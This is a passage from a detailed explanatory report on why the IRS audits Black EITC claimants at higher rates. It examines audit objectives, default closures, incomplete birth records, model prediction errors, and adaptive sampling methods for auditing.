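Lowering the audit rate for Black EITC claimants has a larger effect than raising it for other claimants, because about a third of Black taxpayers claim the credit, compared with about a sixth of non-Black taxpayers. The contribution of EITC audits therefore ranges from 32% to 83% depending on which rate is changed, but it is considerable in every version.

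Official documents often cite a figure of 78%, which matches the calculation that lowers the rate for Black claimants. GAO describes it as the share of the disparity that comes from EITC audits. The Congressional Research Service, using a 2023 draft of the study, attributes 14% of the disparity to differences in claiming the credit, 78% to different audit rates among claimants and 8% to different audit rates among everyone else. Its wording suggests that the 78% applies only to what is left after the 14%, but the three figures add up to 100%, so each is a share of the whole disparity.

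A preliminary 2023 analysis by Hertz and colleagues, also described by the Congressional Research Service, found that auditing Black and non-Black EITC claimants at the same rate would narrow the racial gap by as much as auditing EITC claimants and other taxpayers at the same rate. So the high audit rate for EITC claimants as a whole also contributes to the gap, although different rates among claimants account for most of it in the main breakdown.

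### Evidence from counties and states

Before anyone estimated taxpayers' race, researchers looked at where audits took place. Bloomquist (2019), a former IRS economist, estimated the number of audits in each county. The IRS doesn't publish these numbers, so he applied national audit rates to the returns filed in each county. For incomes from $1 to $75,000 in 2015, he used 1.37% for EITC returns and 0.37% for others.

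He then divided the total estimated audits for 2012 to 2015 by the number of taxpayers. The rate was highest in Humphreys County, Mississippi, at 4.8%, compared with 3.0% for the country.

| Counties | Estimated audits over four years, as a share of taxpayers | Taxpayers claiming the EITC | Nonwhite residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten highest | 4.6% | 51% | 79%, nearly all Black |
| Ten lowest | 2.5% | 10% | 7% |

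Eight of the ten counties with the highest estimated audit rates were in Mississippi. The IRS had said that it ignored location to balance audits across the country. Bloomquist argued that this doesn't produce balance when EITC claimants are concentrated in certain places. But he assumed the same audit rate for every EITC claimant, so his estimates can reflect only who claims the credit. They leave out differences in audit rates among claimants, which made up the larger part of the racial gap in Elzayn and colleagues' main breakdown.

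TIGTA's *The Earned Income Tax Credit Examination Compliance Strategy Can Be Improved* (2021) used data on actual audits. In 2019, the IRS audited 2.5% of EITC claims in Mississippi, eight times the lowest state rate of 0.31%. Louisiana, Alabama, Georgia and Tennessee had the next-highest rates. These rates cover only EITC claims, so differences in how many people claim the credit can't explain the pattern.

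TIGTA found that state audit rates largely followed the share of claims that the DDb's rules had flagged. Mississippi, Louisiana, Alabama and Georgia ranked first to fourth on both measures. But for every 100 flagged returns, the IRS did about 72 EITC audits in Alabama and only 43 in Arkansas. The Congressional Research Service's *Audits of EITC Returns* points out that TIGTA's report doesn't explain why the rules flag more returns in some states.

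Measuring a racial gap in audit rates requires information about individuals. State and county figures can suggest a gap, but a high audit rate in a state with many Black residents doesn't prove that the IRS audits them more than their neighbors. In principle, everyone in Mississippi could face the same high rate.

### Independent checks and other groups

The IRS investigated the issue itself after the first results came out. In 2023, Commissioner Danny Werfel said its initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited more than their share of the population would suggest. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) says that later research by the IRS and the Treasury confirmed the disparities. But that research also relied on estimates of race, so it could share some of the same errors.

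A 2024 working paper by Derby, Dowd and Mortenson provides a stronger check. Elzayn and colleagues report that the paper confirmed the gap in a national sample of people living in certain tax-subsidized apartments, whose tax records were matched to other data. The sample extends beyond the Southern states in the voter tests, but residents of subsidized housing aren't typical taxpayers, so the gap may be a different size among taxpayers overall.

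Much less is known about other racial and ethnic groups. The main estimates combine White, Hispanic, Asian and all other non-Black taxpayers, so a low audit rate for one group could hide a high rate for another. The Congressional Research Service noted in late 2023 that no public study had reported separate results for these groups. The 2024 working paper offers some evidence on them, and Elzayn and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

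### What the estimates leave open

The race probabilities are useful for averages over large groups, but they can't establish the race of any particular taxpayer. Narrowing the range would take better information about race or stronger assumptions, because it isn't a margin of error that shrinks with more tax returns. In a separate calculation, Elzayn and colleagues looked for the smallest and largest gaps consistent with their conditions and the audit data. They got almost the same limits, 0.81 and 1.35 points.

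The estimates also don't show whether anyone at the IRS treated people differently because of their race. Such treatment is unlikely to explain the gap among EITC claimants, because computers select most of their returns and race is not an input. At higher incomes, where selection may not be fully automated, the researchers couldn't rule it out. A gap in audit rates also doesn't show how many errors each group made, or whether the IRS was looking for the kinds of error that one group makes more often.

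## Looking for wrongly claimed credits or for all unpaid tax

Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of the racial gap in audits of EITC claimants to what the IRS was looking for. In their simulations, a model that looks for wrongly claimed credits produces nearly the same gap as the real audits. A model that looks for all unpaid tax reverses the gap, selecting Black claimants less often than others.

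### Audit rates for people with similar errors

The gap could simply reflect larger errors on Black claimants' returns. To check, the researchers needed to compare Black and other claimants who had underreported by the same amount. They used Bayes' rule to combine ordinary audits with random research audits:

Pr(a = 1 | B, δ) = Pr(a = 1 | B) × Pr(δ | a = 1, B) / Pr(δ | B)

As before, a is 1 if the IRS audits the return, B is 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, and δ is the tax owed minus the tax reported. Pr(a = 1 | B) is the group's overall audit rate. Pr(δ | a = 1, B) is the share of the group's ordinary audits that found an error of size δ. Pr(δ | B), which comes from the research audits, is the share of the whole group with such an error.

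Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group, and 20% of those audits find an error of about $4,000. If 10% of the group has an error of that size, the audit rate for people with such an error is 3% × 20% / 10%, or 6%.

Elzayn and colleagues put claimants who hadn't underreported in one category and divided the rest into ten categories by how much they had underreported. Black claimants tended to have larger errors, but in all 11 categories the IRS audited them at a higher rate than other claimants, often a much higher one. Ordinary audits miss errors on items the examiner doesn't check, but this would distort the comparison only if the missed errors differed by race.

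Some other explanations also failed to account for most of the gap. When the researchers compared people with similar incomes and families who prepared their returns in the same way, the gap shrank from 1.96–2.90 percentage points to 1.42–2.09, so more than two-thirds of it remained. Leaving out audits that the IRS opened because two people had claimed the same child made almost no difference.

### Five ways to choose 1.45% of returns

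The IRS audits fewer than 1.5% of EITC returns, so broad categories may not show whose returns contain the very largest errors. If most of those errors were on Black claimants' returns, an agency that pursued those errors would audit Black claimants more often.

To test this, Elzayn and colleagues treated the EITC returns in the research audits as if they were the whole population. They ranked the returns in four ways and each time selected the top 1.45%, the share the IRS actually audited. Two of the rankings were oracles, meaning that they used the true error on every return. One ranked returns by total underreporting, and the other by overclaims of the three refundable credits.

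The other two rankings came from random forest regressions that predicted the same two amounts. The models used largely the same information as the IRS, such as income, deductions and signs that a claimed child might not qualify. They did not use race, gender, age or location. The researchers divided the returns into five parts and scored each part with a model trained on the other four, so no model scored a return it had been trained on.

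| How the returns were chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% | +1.96 |
| All underreporting, oracle | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 |
| All underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 |
| Credit overclaims, oracle | 2.31% | 1.23% | +1.08 |
| Credit overclaims, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | +1.75 |

The two prediction models scored the same returns, used the same method and selected the same number of people. Changing only the objective moved the gap by 3 points. The oracles' results also differed from each other, so prediction errors don't explain the reversal.

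The models that looked for all underreporting selected Black claimants less often at every audit rate the researchers tried, from 0.1% to 3%. This can be true even though Black claimants tend to have larger errors, because an agency that audits 1.45% of returns reaches only the claimants with the very largest errors, who are disproportionately non-Black.

Predicting errors, rather than knowing them, widened the gap in both directions. For credits, the oracle's gap was a little over half the real one, while the prediction model's gap was close to the real one. Racial differences in overclaims therefore explain only part of the real gap, even if the IRS was looking only for overclaims. Prediction errors that differ by race may explain some of the rest.

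The table uses the probabilistic estimator of race. The linear estimator gives larger gaps in the same directions, but the shared direction isn't independent confirmation, because the two estimates always have the same sign. Few of the EITC claimants in the research audits appeared in the North Carolina records used to check the estimates, so the simulated gaps are less certain than the real gap.

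### Claimed children and hidden business income

Elzayn and colleagues looked at the errors on the returns each method selected to see why the objective mattered so much. In the table, "head of household" is a filing status with lower tax rates, mainly for unmarried people who support a child or another relative.

| Returns selected | All underreporting, oracle | Credit overclaims, oracle | All underreporting, predicted | Credit overclaims, predicted |
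|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average underreporting | $22,578 | $9,595 | $10,164 | $5,952 |
| Average credit overclaim | $3,909 | $8,191 | $2,174 | $5,144 |
| Wrongly claimed a dependent | 27% | 80% | 4% | 33% |
| Wrongly filed as head of household | 18% | 71% | 4% | 62% |
| Underreported business income | 86% | 27% | 84% | 31% |

The credit oracle mostly selected people who had claimed a child they weren't entitled to claim. Disallowing one child can eliminate a large credit. The average overclaim on these returns was higher than the maximum EITC because it included the other two credits. But each credit has a maximum, which limits how high any return can score.

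The oracle that looked for all underreporting mostly selected people who had hidden business income. Many had earned far too much to qualify for the EITC but had reported so little that they appeared eligible. About 91% of the returns it selected also contained a credit overclaim, but overclaims made up only 17% of what these people owed, compared with 85% on the returns that the credit oracle selected.

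The rates of the two kinds of error also differ by race. The figures below are shares of all EITC claimants, again calculated with the probabilistic estimator. The last three rows group everyone who hid business income by the amount they hid.

| Share of EITC claimants who | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly claimed a dependent | 26.6% | 16.3% |
| Wrongly filed as head of household | 33.5% | 19.3% |
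| Underreported business income | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Were in the top 10% for hidden business income | 1.03% | 1.97% |
| Were in the top 5% | 0.40% | 1.01% |
| Were in the top 1% | 0.05% | 0.21% |

Black claimants were only slightly less likely than others to hide some business income. The difference grew with the amount hidden, and other claimants were four times as likely as Black claimants to be in the top 1%. These large amounts matter most to an agency that audits so few people. The top 10% for hidden business income make up a little under 2% of EITC claimants, about as many people as the IRS audits.

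A rough calculation shows how much disparity the type of error alone could produce. An agency that picked at random from returns with a wrongly claimed dependent would audit Black claimants at 1.6 times the rate of others (26.6 / 16.3). If it picked at random from the top 10% for hidden business income, it would audit Black claimants at about half the rate of others (1.03 / 1.97). The corresponding ratios for the two oracles are 1.9 and slightly under 0.5.

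Errors over children are more common among Black claimants. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because the rules don't fit unmarried couples well, but their study doesn't establish the cause. For example, a man who lives with his partner and helps support her child generally can't claim that child unless he is the child's father or married to her.

The Congressional Research Service describes two other possible explanations from IRS research. The EITC and the child tax credit count children under different rules, which may especially confuse unmarried parents. Tax preparers who submit many improper EITC claims also have disproportionately Black clients. The comparison of people who prepared their returns in the same way doesn't rule out the preparer explanation, because it separated people who did their own taxes from those who paid someone but didn't distinguish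 between preparers.

### Evidence that the IRS was looking for credits

The simulations show only what each objective would do, so Elzayn and colleagues relied on indirect evidence to infer which one the IRS used.

According to government documents, the DDb, which selected about three-quarters of the EITC audits for 2014, is meant to find taxpayers who don't meet the rules for refundable credits. IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel gave a similar description in a May 2023 letter to the Senate. He wrote that the agency was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims", as Shaw reports in *How the Tax World Has Responded to Stanford's Study*.

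The credit prediction model produced a gap of 1.75 points, which was also close to the real 1.96. This is weaker evidence, since two methods can produce the same gap while selecting different people. The researchers therefore applied simplified versions of their prediction models to all 28 million EITC returns for 2014 and compared the scores with the IRS's audit decisions. Returns with high predicted overclaims were much more likely to have been audited, but high predicted underreporting of all kinds was much more weakly related to audits.

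The mix of audited returns is also consistent with a focus on wrongly claimed credits. Returns with substantial business income (gross receipts above $25,000) made up 4% of real EITC audits, 3% of the returns selected by the credit prediction model, and 93% of those selected by the model for all underreporting. The IRS audited 0.96% of EITC claimants with substantial business income and 1.46% of the rest, although the largest errors tend to involve business income. But audits of businesses cost more, so a tight budget could have produced the same pattern even if the IRS cared about every kind of unpaid tax.

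The combined evidence is good reason to think that the objective contributed to the gap, but its exact share is unknown because nobody has rerun the IRS's own system with a different objective.

### A finding about the no-change rate that changed

Elzayn and colleagues gave a second explanation in the first public draft of the study, in January 2023. They reported that designing a model to minimize the no-change rate tends to raise the audit rate for Black taxpayers. Stanford HAI's article *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023) described the test behind this claim. A model that predicted whether a person had underreported by at least $100 selected more Black taxpayers than one that predicted the amount underreported.

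Evelyn Smith, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that people with lower incomes have less opportunity to underreport large amounts. That explanation makes sense for a model that looks for all underreporting, and the tax blog Procedurally Taxing also described the test as using such a model. But the IRS seems to have been looking mainly for wrongly claimed credits.

The revised paper (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) compares the two kinds of prediction for both objectives. The effect depends on the objective.

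| Objective | Ranked by predicted dollars | Ranked by the chance of an error above $100 |
|---|---|---|
| All underreporting | Black claimants selected less often than others (−1.26 points) | The gap moves up, toward more audits of Black claimants |
| Credit overclaims | Black claimants selected more often than others (+1.75 points) | The gap moves down, toward fewer audits of Black claimants |

If the IRS was pursuing credit overclaims, the second row applies. In that row, a model designed to avoid audits that find nothing produces a smaller racial gap than one designed to find the most dollars. The researchers concluded that the choice between these two kinds of prediction doesn't appear to explain the real gap. They also tried thresholds other than $100 and found no systematic relationship between the threshold and the gap.

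The reversal probably occurs because the rankings put different errors first. When a model looks for all unpaid tax, ranking by dollars favors rare, very large amounts of hidden business income. Ranking by the chance of an error ignores its size, so more common mistakes, such as those about children, can rank higher. When a model looks only for wrongly claimed credits, ranking by dollars favors the largest overclaims, which usually involve children. Ranking by the chance of an error also picks up smaller overclaims with other causes.

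The earlier finding still circulates. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, reproduces the draft's summary. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* attributes the racial gap to the IRS selecting returns by the chance of an underpayment instead of its size. The revised results suggest that ranking returns by dollars would widen the gap if the IRS kept looking for credit overclaims, so this explanation could now mislead readers into thinking that such a ranking would fix the problem.

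GAO found that the IRS judges the DDb mainly by its no-change rate, so examining that rate in the draft made sense. But the simulation doesn't fully reproduce it. The simulation uses errors that examiners established in research audits, while the IRS also counts an audit as a change when the taxpayer doesn't reply. The revised finding therefore doesn't rule out that the official no-change rate affects racial disparities.

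It also doesn't conflict with the findings on income by Black and colleagues, who studied taxpayers at all incomes. The simulations here cover only EITC claimants, so they can't shift audits to wealthy people who don't claim the credit.

### What a change of objective would cost

If an agency stopped looking mainly for credit overclaims, its examiners would spend less time checking where children live and more time checking business income and deductions. That work costs more. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income takes about $370 in examiner pay, compared with $23 for other EITC returns.

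Elzayn and colleagues estimated the annual cost of the change, holding the number of EITC audits fixed. They made a second estimate using the longer hours that examiners spend on research audits.

| | Credit overclaims, predicted | All underreporting, predicted | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns with substantial business income | 3% | 93% | 90 points |
| Cost at ordinary audit hours | $13 million | $134 million | $121 million |
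| Cost at research audit hours | $113 million | $408 million | $295 million |
| Underreporting detected | $2.30 billion | $4.11 billion | $1.81 billion |

At ordinary audit hours, costs would rise about tenfold, but the agency would detect $15 more in underreporting for each additional dollar it spent. At research audit hours, it would detect about $6 more per additional dollar. Even the credit oracle, which had the exact amount of every overclaim, detected only $3.98 billion in unpaid tax, less than an imperfect model that looked for all underreporting.

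Shaw reports that Thomas Hertz, an IRS researcher who co-wrote the study, cautioned at a conference in June 2023 that the revenue estimates hold only if every audit is a full research audit. Those take about 18 hours each, compared with about an hour and a half for the mail audits that most audited EITC claimants receive. The roughly 408,000 EITC audits of 2014 returns would then take more than 7 million hours instead of about 600,000.

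The estimate based on research audit hours addresses part of this objection, because it matches the errors found in those audits with the time it took to find them. But it still leaves out overhead and collection costs, and it counts recommended adjustments whether or not the IRS would receive the money. This probably biases the estimate in favor of the broader objective, because collecting tax on hidden business income is often harder than withholding a disputed credit.

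### If the budget stays the same

Even if looking for all unpaid tax is worth the extra cost, the IRS may not have the money or trained examiners to do it. Elzayn and colleagues say the agency would probably have to do fewer EITC audits in the short term.

The reduction would probably be large. With the model for all underreporting, the average audit would cost about $344 in examiner pay, so $13 million would cover about 38,000 audits, less than a tenth of the current number. To detect the same $2.3 billion as the credit model, each of those audits would have to find about $60,000 on average. The average at the full number of audits was $10,164. Audits of the 38,000 returns with the highest scores would find more than that on average, but probably not six times as much.

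The researchers tested whether audit costs would change the racial pattern. They subtracted the cost of each audit from the amount it was likely to find, ranked the returns again and got much the same results. Subtraction makes little difference because the audits find thousands of dollars and cost at most a few hundred. Subtracting costs is reasonable when the number of audits is fixed and money is available.

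With a fixed budget, the agency should instead rank returns by the expected amount divided by the cost of the audit, as in the knapsack problem. An audit of a return with substantial business income costs 16 times as much as an audit of a simple return, so it would have to find 16 times as much to rank equally. If costs are based on the hours spent on research audits, it would have to find about four times as much. An agency that ranked returns this way would keep doing many of the cheap audits that check claimed children, even if it valued every dollar of unpaid tax equally.

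The IRS could lower the cost by auditing more business returns by mail. This may work for deductions, since an examiner can ask for receipts, but hidden income is harder to find by letter. The IRS said in 2023 that it planned to study the idea.

### With the same share of business returns

The agency could also change its objective without changing how many business returns it audits. Elzayn and colleagues simulated this by requiring each model to select returns with and without substantial business income in the same proportions as the IRS's real audits. The models could choose only which returns to audit within each group.

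Under this limit, the models that looked for all underreporting selected more Black claimants than before. Limiting business audits shifts audits toward claimants without business income, a group with a larger share of Black taxpayers. Stanford HAI reported, from the 2023 draft, that Black taxpayers were about 10% of EITC claimants with business income and 20% of those without it.

But the models that looked for all unpaid tax still selected Black claimants less often than the models that looked for credits, and less often than the IRS did. So the shift toward business returns explains only part of the difference between the objectives. An agency that can't afford more business audits could still narrow the racial gap by looking for all unpaid tax within each group of returns, though it could narrow the gap further if it also audited more businesses.

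## Unanswered letters, missing records and other faults in the data

Whatever a selection model looks for, it learns from past audits and relies on the information attached to each new return. If those records are wrong or incomplete, an agency with a sensible objective can still audit the wrong people. The IRS records an error in many EITC audits where the taxpayer never replied, and its data on claimed children has more gaps for Black taxpayers than for others.

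### Audits that end without an answer

When the IRS audits an EITC claim by mail, it typically gives the taxpayer 30 days to send documents, such as a birth certificate or school records. A default closure can mean that the taxpayer never replied, stopped replying partway through or sent too little proof, or that the letter went to an old address. In a pre-refund audit, the IRS records a default closure as a change to the return, as it would if an examiner had shown that the claimed child lived elsewhere.

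*The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2018) examined how 1.3 million of these audits ended. The study covers tax years 2008 to 2015 and includes about a third of all mail audits of EITC claims. The ranges in the table reflect differences between wage earners and self-employed people.

| Outcome | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| Credit disallowed after undelivered mail, no reply or an insufficient reply | 76% to 80% |
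| Credit disallowed in full, and the taxpayer agreed | 13% to 15% |
| Credit allowed in full | 5% to 7% |
| Credit allowed in part | under 2% |

The IRS had to open about 667 audits to confirm 100 ineligible claimants. The sample leaves out returns with the highest risk scores because the IRS audited all of them, and the researchers needed similar unaudited returns for comparison.

The share of default closures may be lower among EITC audits as a whole. IRS officials told GAO that 25% to 36% of the audits selected by the DDb in fiscal years 2017 to 2022 closed because the taxpayer didn't respond. In 2023, about 60% of default closures were due to nonresponse. If that proportion held in the earlier years, default closures made up roughly 42% to 60% of DDb audits.

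### How many of these people qualified

There is no direct count of people who qualified for the credit but lost it by default, because the IRS never saw their evidence. IRS officials told GAO that some nonrespondents are probably eligible, but that past research didn't suggest a large number.

Some indirect evidence suggests the number isn't trivial. In the audits that Guyton and colleagues studied, about three in ten taxpayers proved their whole claim, counting only those who either did so or agreed to lose the whole credit. The rate could be lower among people who didn't reply, since those with good documents have more reason to answer.

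Research audits provide another check, because examiners contact taxpayers personally and few fail to respond. Elzayn and colleagues used them to test a DDb measure that flags claimed children who may not meet the residency or relationship rules. Roughly a third of the Black claimants it flagged, and half of the others, did not have this problem. But the DDb ranks flagged returns before selecting any, so the share without the problem may be smaller among the people it selects.

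Later claims for the same children are harder to interpret. An audit made taxpayers about 25 percentage points less likely to claim the same child the next year. In a third to a half of these cases, someone else claimed the child, which suggests that the first claim was often wrong. In the rest, nobody claimed the child, and some of these children may have lived with an eligible parent who had given up on the credit.

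Guyton and colleagues also estimate that 30% to 40% of audited taxpayers who appeared eligible the following year didn't claim the EITC. Claims fell mainly among people who had lost the credit in the audit, most of whom have to file an extra form to claim it again. People whose claims the IRS had allowed behaved much like people it hadn't audited.

### Three no-change rates

Default closures make the no-change rate look better because they add to the number of audits without adding to the number that found nothing. In 2024, GAO asked the IRS to calculate three versions of the rate:

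- the share of all audits that end with no change
- the same share, leaving out all default closures
- the same share, leaving out only default closures in which the taxpayer didn't respond

A hypothetical agency runs two audit programs, one for credits based on children and one for education credits. It does 1,000 audits in each.

| | Child credits | Education credits |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 150 |
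| Error confirmed with the taxpayer | 200 | 650 |
| No response | 420 | 120 |
| Insufficient response | 280 | 80 |
| **No-change rate, all audits** | 10% | 15% |
| **Without any default closures** | 33% | 19% |
| **Without nonresponse only** | 17% | 17% |

By the usual measure, the child credit program looks better than the other program at avoiding audits of people who did nothing wrong. It looks much worse if the agency leaves out all default closures, and the two programs look the same if it leaves out only nonresponse cases.

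None of the three is necessarily the true rate, which depends on the share of default closures in which the taxpayer qualified. If that share is e, then:

True no-change rate = (no-change audits + e × default closures) / all audits

For the child credit program, the true qualification rate is 10% if nobody who defaulted qualified, 24% if a fifth did, and 33% if a third did. A third of the people who completed their audits qualified, so leaving out default closures gives an accurate rate only if people who defaulted were just as likely to qualify.

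The choice of rate can affect who gets audited next. The division that handles refundable credits plans its audits using past results, including no-change and default rates. The DDb's scoring model from 2009 until 2024 used patterns in past audit data that predicted a change to the return. If nonresponse counts as a change, such a model can learn to select people who are unlikely to answer a letter.

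People with low incomes tend to move more often, so the letters may not reach them. Those without a bank account may also find it harder to document their income. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely than others to respond, but IRS officials said they had estimated that nonresponse overstated errors by a similar amount for both groups. If so, default closures make both groups look less compliant than they are, but may add little to the racial gap.

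In the pilot of the DDb's new scoring model, the no-change rate fell, but a high share of the audits were default closures. GAO warned that the new model may therefore still reflect biases. In January 2025, the IRS said it planned to include all three rates in its annual review of the DDb that June, and GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

### Missing fathers

The DDb checks claimed children against birth records, which are often incomplete. Elzayn and colleagues looked at the records for children claimed for the EITC on 2014 returns.

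| Missing from the child's record | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Father's Social Security number | 53.6% | 36.9% |
| Mother's Social Security number | 15.0% | 15.5% |

The columns show the estimated race of the person claiming the child, not the child's race. Birth certificates are more likely to name the father when the parents are married, and marriage rates are lower among Black parents.

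A missing number matters because the DDb is less likely to flag a return when outside records support it. Suppose two unmarried fathers each live with a daughter and file identical returns, but only the first father's number is in his daughter's birth record. The DDb can then confirm only the first father's relationship to his child. In actual audits, the racial gap was especially large among unmarried men who claimed children, which fits this explanation but doesn't show how much of the gap the missing numbers caused.

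The IRS has since worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents' numbers. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), this considerably reduced the gaps, particularly for mothers. Many fathers' numbers are still missing, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White fathers. Filling in mothers' numbers probably did little to narrow the gap between Black and other taxpayers, since those numbers were missing about equally often for both groups.

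Even complete birth records couldn't directly confirm that a grandmother or uncle qualifies, because they link children only to their parents. The DDb also uses the federal registry of child support orders and custody, which can be out of date because parents have to report changes themselves. In 2011, the IRS found the registry too unreliable to justify denying credits without an audit, but kept using it to choose whom to audit.

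Some of the DDb's own risk scores were also old. GAO found scores that differed by sex and that the IRS hadn't updated since 2001. Under the scoring model that the IRS replaced in 2024, a return could get a lower score than another return even if it broke all the same rules and several more.

### Prediction errors that differ by race

Incomplete records are one reason a model can make more mistakes about one group than another. In simulated audits that targeted credit overclaims, the racial gap was 1.08 percentage points with the oracle and 1.75 with the prediction model, close to the real gap of 1.96.

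Elzayn and colleagues worked out how prediction errors raised the gap from 1.08 to 1.75. They called a claimant a false positive if only the model selected them, and a false negative if only the oracle did. A false positive may still have overclaimed, because the oracle selects only the largest overclaims. Of the returns the model selected, 85.5% contained some overclaim.

Their error rates imply these numbers for every 100,000 claimants in each group:

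| | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the oracle | 2,309 | 1,230 |
| Selected by both the oracle and the model | 657 | 218 |
| Selected by the model only (false positives) | 2,184 | 875 |
| All selected by the model | 2,841 | 1,093 |

The model missed most of the people the oracle would have chosen, and most of those it selected instead were false positives. To separate the effects, let c be the share of a group that the oracle selects. Let π be the false positive rate, which is the share of everyone else that the model selects. Let ν be the false negative rate, which is the share of the oracle's choices that the model misses. The subscripts B and N stand for Black and non-Black claimants, and D is the racial gap:

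D_model = (1 − c_N)(π_B − π_N) + c_N(ν_N − ν_B) + D_oracle(1 − ν_B − π_B)

| Source of the model's gap | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Higher false positive rate for Black claimants (2.2% against 0.9%) | 1.333 |
| Lower false negative rate for Black claimants (72% against 82%) | 0.132 |
| Real differences in large overclaims | 0.283 |
| Total | 1.748 |

Real differences contribute only 0.283 points to the model's gap, compared with 1.079 under the oracle, because the model is so inaccurate. If it chose people at random, ν and π would add up to 1 and this part of the gap would disappear. About three-quarters of the model's gap comes from the difference in false positive rates.

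The IRS's own measure of whether claiming a child is likely to break the rules has a similar pattern of errors. The figures below compare it with research audits of EITC claimants with dependents. The first and last rows are approximate because they are calculated from rounded shares.

| | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a problem with a claimed child | 29% | 19% |
| Flagged despite having no problem | 5% | 3% |
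| Not flagged despite having a problem | 76% | 84% |
| Flagged claimants who did have a problem | 64% | 50% |

Black claimants with no problem were more likely than others to be flagged, but a flag on a Black claimant's return was also more likely to be correct. Both can happen when a problem is more common in one group, because more people in that group have returns that look doubtful, including some whose claims are valid. A higher false positive rate therefore doesn't prove that the data are worse for Black taxpayers. The fathers' missing numbers are more direct evidence that the data are worse.

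### Removing six features

A feature is a piece of information that a model uses, such as an amount on the return or a match with an outside record. Elzayn and colleagues tested whether their credit model could do without some of the features linked to race. Six of its 20 most important features were distributed very unevenly between Black and other claimants, so the researchers retrained the model without those six.

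At the IRS's actual audit rate of 1.45%, the new model performed about as well, but its racial gap was substantially smaller. This is possible because an agency that audits so few people mainly needs to identify the largest overclaims, and a feature can improve predictions for claimants in general without helping much with that.

The researchers could not name the six features because the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential. They caution that dropping the same six might not work in the IRS's own system, which their model only approximates. The test shows an agency may be able to reduce a racial gap without changing its objective or finding much less overclaimed money.

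They also looked for a single feature that was closely tied to race and predicted underreporting so well that the IRS could hardly ignore it. They trained very simple models on one feature at a time, and no feature stood out in both respects.

### Learning only from returns already chosen

Even accurate records of ordinary audits can mislead a model because of the selective labels problem: they contain no results for the returns that nobody audited. An agency wants to know the expected error on any return with features x, but ordinary audits show the expected error only on returns with those features that it chose to audit:

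E(δ | x, a = 1) instead of E(δ | x)

The error rate among audited returns can differ from the rate among all returns, even for a kind of return that the agency audits often. Suppose it audits landscapers only when a former employee reports them, and 80% of those audits find hidden income. The tip doesn't appear on the tax return, so a model trained on the results would estimate an 80% chance of an error for every landscaper. The true rate for all landscapers might be 30%.

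The IRS avoids this problem by using random research audits, rather than ordinary ones, to train its DIF score and to estimate how much individuals underreport. But random selection puts many people who owe nothing through an audit, and it collects far less money than choosing returns that look suspicious.

Henderson and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of audit in one program that would collect unpaid tax and still estimate the average error on all returns. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, starts with a model's prediction of the adjustment to each return. It can set aside some audits for the returns with the highest predictions. It then groups returns by prediction and selects at random, choosing more often from the groups with higher predictions. Every return has some chance of selection, and the agency knows that chance.

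Knowing the chance allows the agency to correct for its uneven choices. It divides each result by the return's probability of selection, a technique known as Horvitz-Thompson estimation. For example, a hypothetical agency has 1,000 returns:

| Group | Returns | Chance of audit | Audits | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 50% | 50 | $8,000 |
| Low risk | 900 | 2% | 18 | $500 |

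The average across the 68 audits is about $6,000, which is far too high for the population as a whole. With the correction, each high-risk audit counts for two returns and each low-risk audit for 50:

(50 × $8,000 / 0.5 + 18 × $500 / 0.02) / 1,000 = $1,250

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the agency repeated the selection many times. But a single estimate can be far off. If one of the 18 low-risk audits found an extra $20,000, the estimate would rise by $1,000.

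### Revenue and accuracy in the test

Henderson and colleagues tested several methods on research audits from 2006 to 2014. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice, so every method chose at random for the first two years. The researchers ran the test 20 times with different subsets of the data.

The greedy method always chose the returns with the largest predicted adjustments. A mixed method chose some returns at random and the rest by prediction. An optimistic method gave extra weight to returns with uncertain predictions. In the table, bias is the difference between the average estimate of the population's error and the true value, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates, both as percentages of the true value.

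| Method | Adjustments found | Bias | Spread | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Mixed, estimated by the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
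| Mixed, estimated from its random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Every other method found more than three times as much as random selection, but the differences between those methods were too small to be sure which was best. They also audited fewer people who owed little or nothing. With random selection, about 319 of each year's 600 audits ended with no substantial change, compared with about 230 for the second version of Adaptive Bin Sampling.

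Adaptive Bin Sampling almost eliminated the bias, but its individual estimates varied widely. The mixed method with a model-based estimate would usually have come closer to the truth in this test, despite its bias. Henderson and colleagues still prefer the unbiased method for public agencies, because nothing guarantees that a model's bias will stay small. A larger program would also reduce the spread of Adaptive Bin Sampling's estimates, but not necessarily a model's bias. With 15,000 audits a year, about as many as the IRS's research program, a spread of 24.5% might fall to about 5% if it shrank at the usual statistical rate.

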